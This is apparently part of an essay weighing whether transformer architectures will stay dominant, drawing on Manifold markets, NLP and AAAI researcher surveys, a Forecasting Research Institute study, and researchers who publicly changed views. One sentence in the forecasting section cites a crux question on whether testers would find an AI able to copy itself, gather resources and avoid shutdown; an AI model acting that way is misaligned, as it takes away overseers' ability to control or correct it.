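- In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, where SOTA means state of the art, a model counts if it is "recognizable as a transformer with modifications". K3 would probably pass. Traders put the chance at 97 percent in December 2025, and the rules favoured them, since a result too close to call would also count as a win for transformers.
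- Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to do most of the mixing of information between tokens. K3 passes, but only because linear attention counts.
- Under Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, a "significant fusion of a transformer with other components" is a different architecture, and K3 could well be one. Its three traders gave such an advance a 46 percent chance, though the new model must also be significantly better than earlier ones.

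Traders in Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* see a 16 percent chance that transformers will lose their dominance, under rules that do not count hybrids against them. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), from the nonprofit laboratory Ai2, instead treats hybrids as a rival architecture that has "begun to challenge the standard transformer" and can match or beat it on standard benchmarks.

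Frankle looks very likely to win if "transformer" is defined broadly. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found only transformers among the top ten models on benchmarks. If the definition is narrow, the two men may not have enough information to settle the bet, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose so little about their leading models. A better bet would have set a numerical threshold, such as full attention in at least half the layers of the best model whose design is public.

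### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

People who forecast on public websites may know little about AI. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) instead surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), asking them to give their own answers and guess their colleagues'. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. Of the 480 people who completed it, the paper analysed the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main publications, about 5 percent of everyone in the field who met that criterion.

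One statement in the survey was that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. Of those who took a side, 17 percent agreed, but respondents had expected, on average, that 47 percent would. This was the largest gap for any question in the survey.

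The method can't explain a gap of this size. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five ranges, and Michael and colleagues counted each guess as the middle of its range, so if everyone had correctly chosen 0 to 20 percent, the average guess would have been 10 percent. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average over the whole survey, more than any other group.

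The sample may have understated support for scaling, since only 22 percent of respondents worked in industry. Academics and industry researchers differed by 24 points on whether private firms have too much influence. If they differed as much on scaling, and half the field worked in industry, total support would still be only about 24 percent. The sample also had too many Americans and probably too many Twitter users, since Michael and colleagues advertised the survey there.

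Researchers who misjudge their colleagues' opinions may not act on their own opinions. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who expects reviewers not to value an important topic and so avoids it. A field could therefore neglect alternatives that most of its members want explored. In 2022, more than 72 percent of respondents thought the field focused too much on scale. Fifty percent thought some important problems would need explicit linguistic structure, and 51 percent thought some would need strong assumptions designed by experts. Respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues held these last two opinions.

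However, it is easier to doubt that scale is enough than to find something better. Language models have improved enormously since 2022 without explicit grammar, so the view of the half who thought linguistic structure was necessary looks less convincing than it did then. They could still be right, because the question was only about "some" important problems. In the survey, 61 percent also thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw clearly on linguistics or cognitive science.

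### The 2025 survey on general intelligence

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a broader question for a report it published in March 2025. Landymore reports in *Tip the Scales* that 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67 percent of the participants worked in academia and 53 percent lived in North America. Researchers at the laboratories that build the largest models were therefore probably a small part of the sample.

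Measuring whether researchers have changed their minds would require asking the same people the same question twice, and the two surveys differed in both respondents and questions. In 2022, 83 percent of those who took a side rejected the strong claim for scaling, which was about language problems. In 2025, 76 percent doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, but the AAAI's respondents came from all of AI. The lower figure in 2025 therefore may not mean that researchers became slightly more optimistic.

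The AAAI's question also covers every current approach, so it can't isolate opinions about transformers. The panel of 24 researchers behind the report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory of specific events. Respondents would answer "unlikely" whether they expected the fix to come from a new architecture or from a transformer with a different training method or an external memory.

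Another part of the survey helps explain why test results may not persuade people. AAAI (2025) reports that 75 percent of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, and only 8 percent disagreed. Forty percent chose the lack of suitable methods as the biggest obstacle to evaluation. A researcher who distrusts the tests has a decent reason not to change position when a model scores highly, whether the model is a transformer or a rival. But the same researcher may distrust only the scores that are unwelcome.

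No more recent survey seems to have asked AI researchers directly which architecture they expect to lead, or what result would make them switch. The survey evidence does indicate that many experts work on transformers even though they think something else is needed, which counts against the idea that most work on them because they think transformers are enough.

### Do long arguments change minds?

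The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this on the risk that AI poses to humanity. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried participants were experts on the subject, while most of the sceptics were generalists with excellent forecasting records. For about two months they read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for the questions that divided them.

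Neither group changed its mind much. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

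In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its forecasting panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasters who adjust properly to evidence should be surprised about as often by slow progress as by fast progress. If the same experts keep underestimating progress, they are probably learning too little from each surprise.

Neither study measured opinions about architecture. Disputes about architecture should be easier to resolve than the question about catastrophe, which covers the period to 2100, because a training run can produce an answer within months. Most of the progress that the experts underestimated came from transformers and their close relatives. This evidence suggests that they had too little faith in the dominant approach, whereas advocates of rival architectures complain that researchers have too much.

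### People who changed sides in public

Some researchers have changed their minds, or at least spoken out, including some who helped invent the transformer. They are poor evidence about researchers in general, because journalists are more likely to cover an inventor who turns against his invention than one who keeps using it. Most of these people also stand to gain from what they say.

Llion Jones, who co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, said in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers, VentureBeat reported. He had decided to spend much less of his time on them and look for what comes next. This changed what he works on, but he may still think transformers are the best design available. He is also chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that develops alternatives and benefits if investors think the field has become too narrow.

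Łukasz Kaiser, another co-author, worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, which are built on transformers, and invested in Pathway, the startup behind the BDH architecture. He may have invested without expecting BDH to win, because a stake that would pay back 30 times its price on success is worth buying at any chance of success above about 3 percent.

Pathway also held a public debate on the transformer's future in May 2026. It was not a neutral host, because it sells one of the competing architectures. Even with a neutral host, a debate can show that people changed their minds only if someone asks for their views before and after.

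Jerry Tworek's move is more clearly a change of direction. At OpenAI he worked on reinforcement learning for its reasoning models. When he left, he said that transformers were "pretty clearly not" the last technology that machine learning would need, according to a Manifold page on that question. He has since started a company to look for new kinds of model. His statement deserves some weight because he had seen first-hand how much reinforcement learning could improve a transformer. But outsiders can't see the results that convinced him, and a founder who has raised money for an alternative would find it hard to change back.

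The same page contrasts Tworek with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis denies that today's large models are a dead end and expects them to be a key part of any AGI, but he thinks one or two more breakthroughs are probably needed, for example in memory or continual learning. Both men therefore think today's technology isn't sufficient, but they disagree about whether the missing pieces will be added to the transformer or replace it. Each runs a company that would profit if he were right.

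Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is betting that a new architecture will come, according to Dubach. This is more surprising from the head of a company that earns its money from transformers, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that past spending has made laboratories unwilling to consider alternatives. But Altman also has a reason to promise breakthroughs, because OpenAI depends on investors who expect them. Dubach agrees with him and cites a proof that no method can compute full attention in much less than quadratic time unless a widely believed mathematical conjecture is false. The proof is a reason to look for alternatives to full attention, but it doesn't show that any of them will work as well.

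LeCun still argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He already held this view as chief AI scientist at Meta, which was investing in large transformers, so the money AMI has raised can't have produced it. But the money does make the view harder to give up. A laboratory that has spent heavily on transformers has something to lose by admitting a mistake, and so does a founder who has raised a lot of money to replace them. The sunk cost experiments are therefore a reason to be as wary of challengers as of the companies they want to displace.
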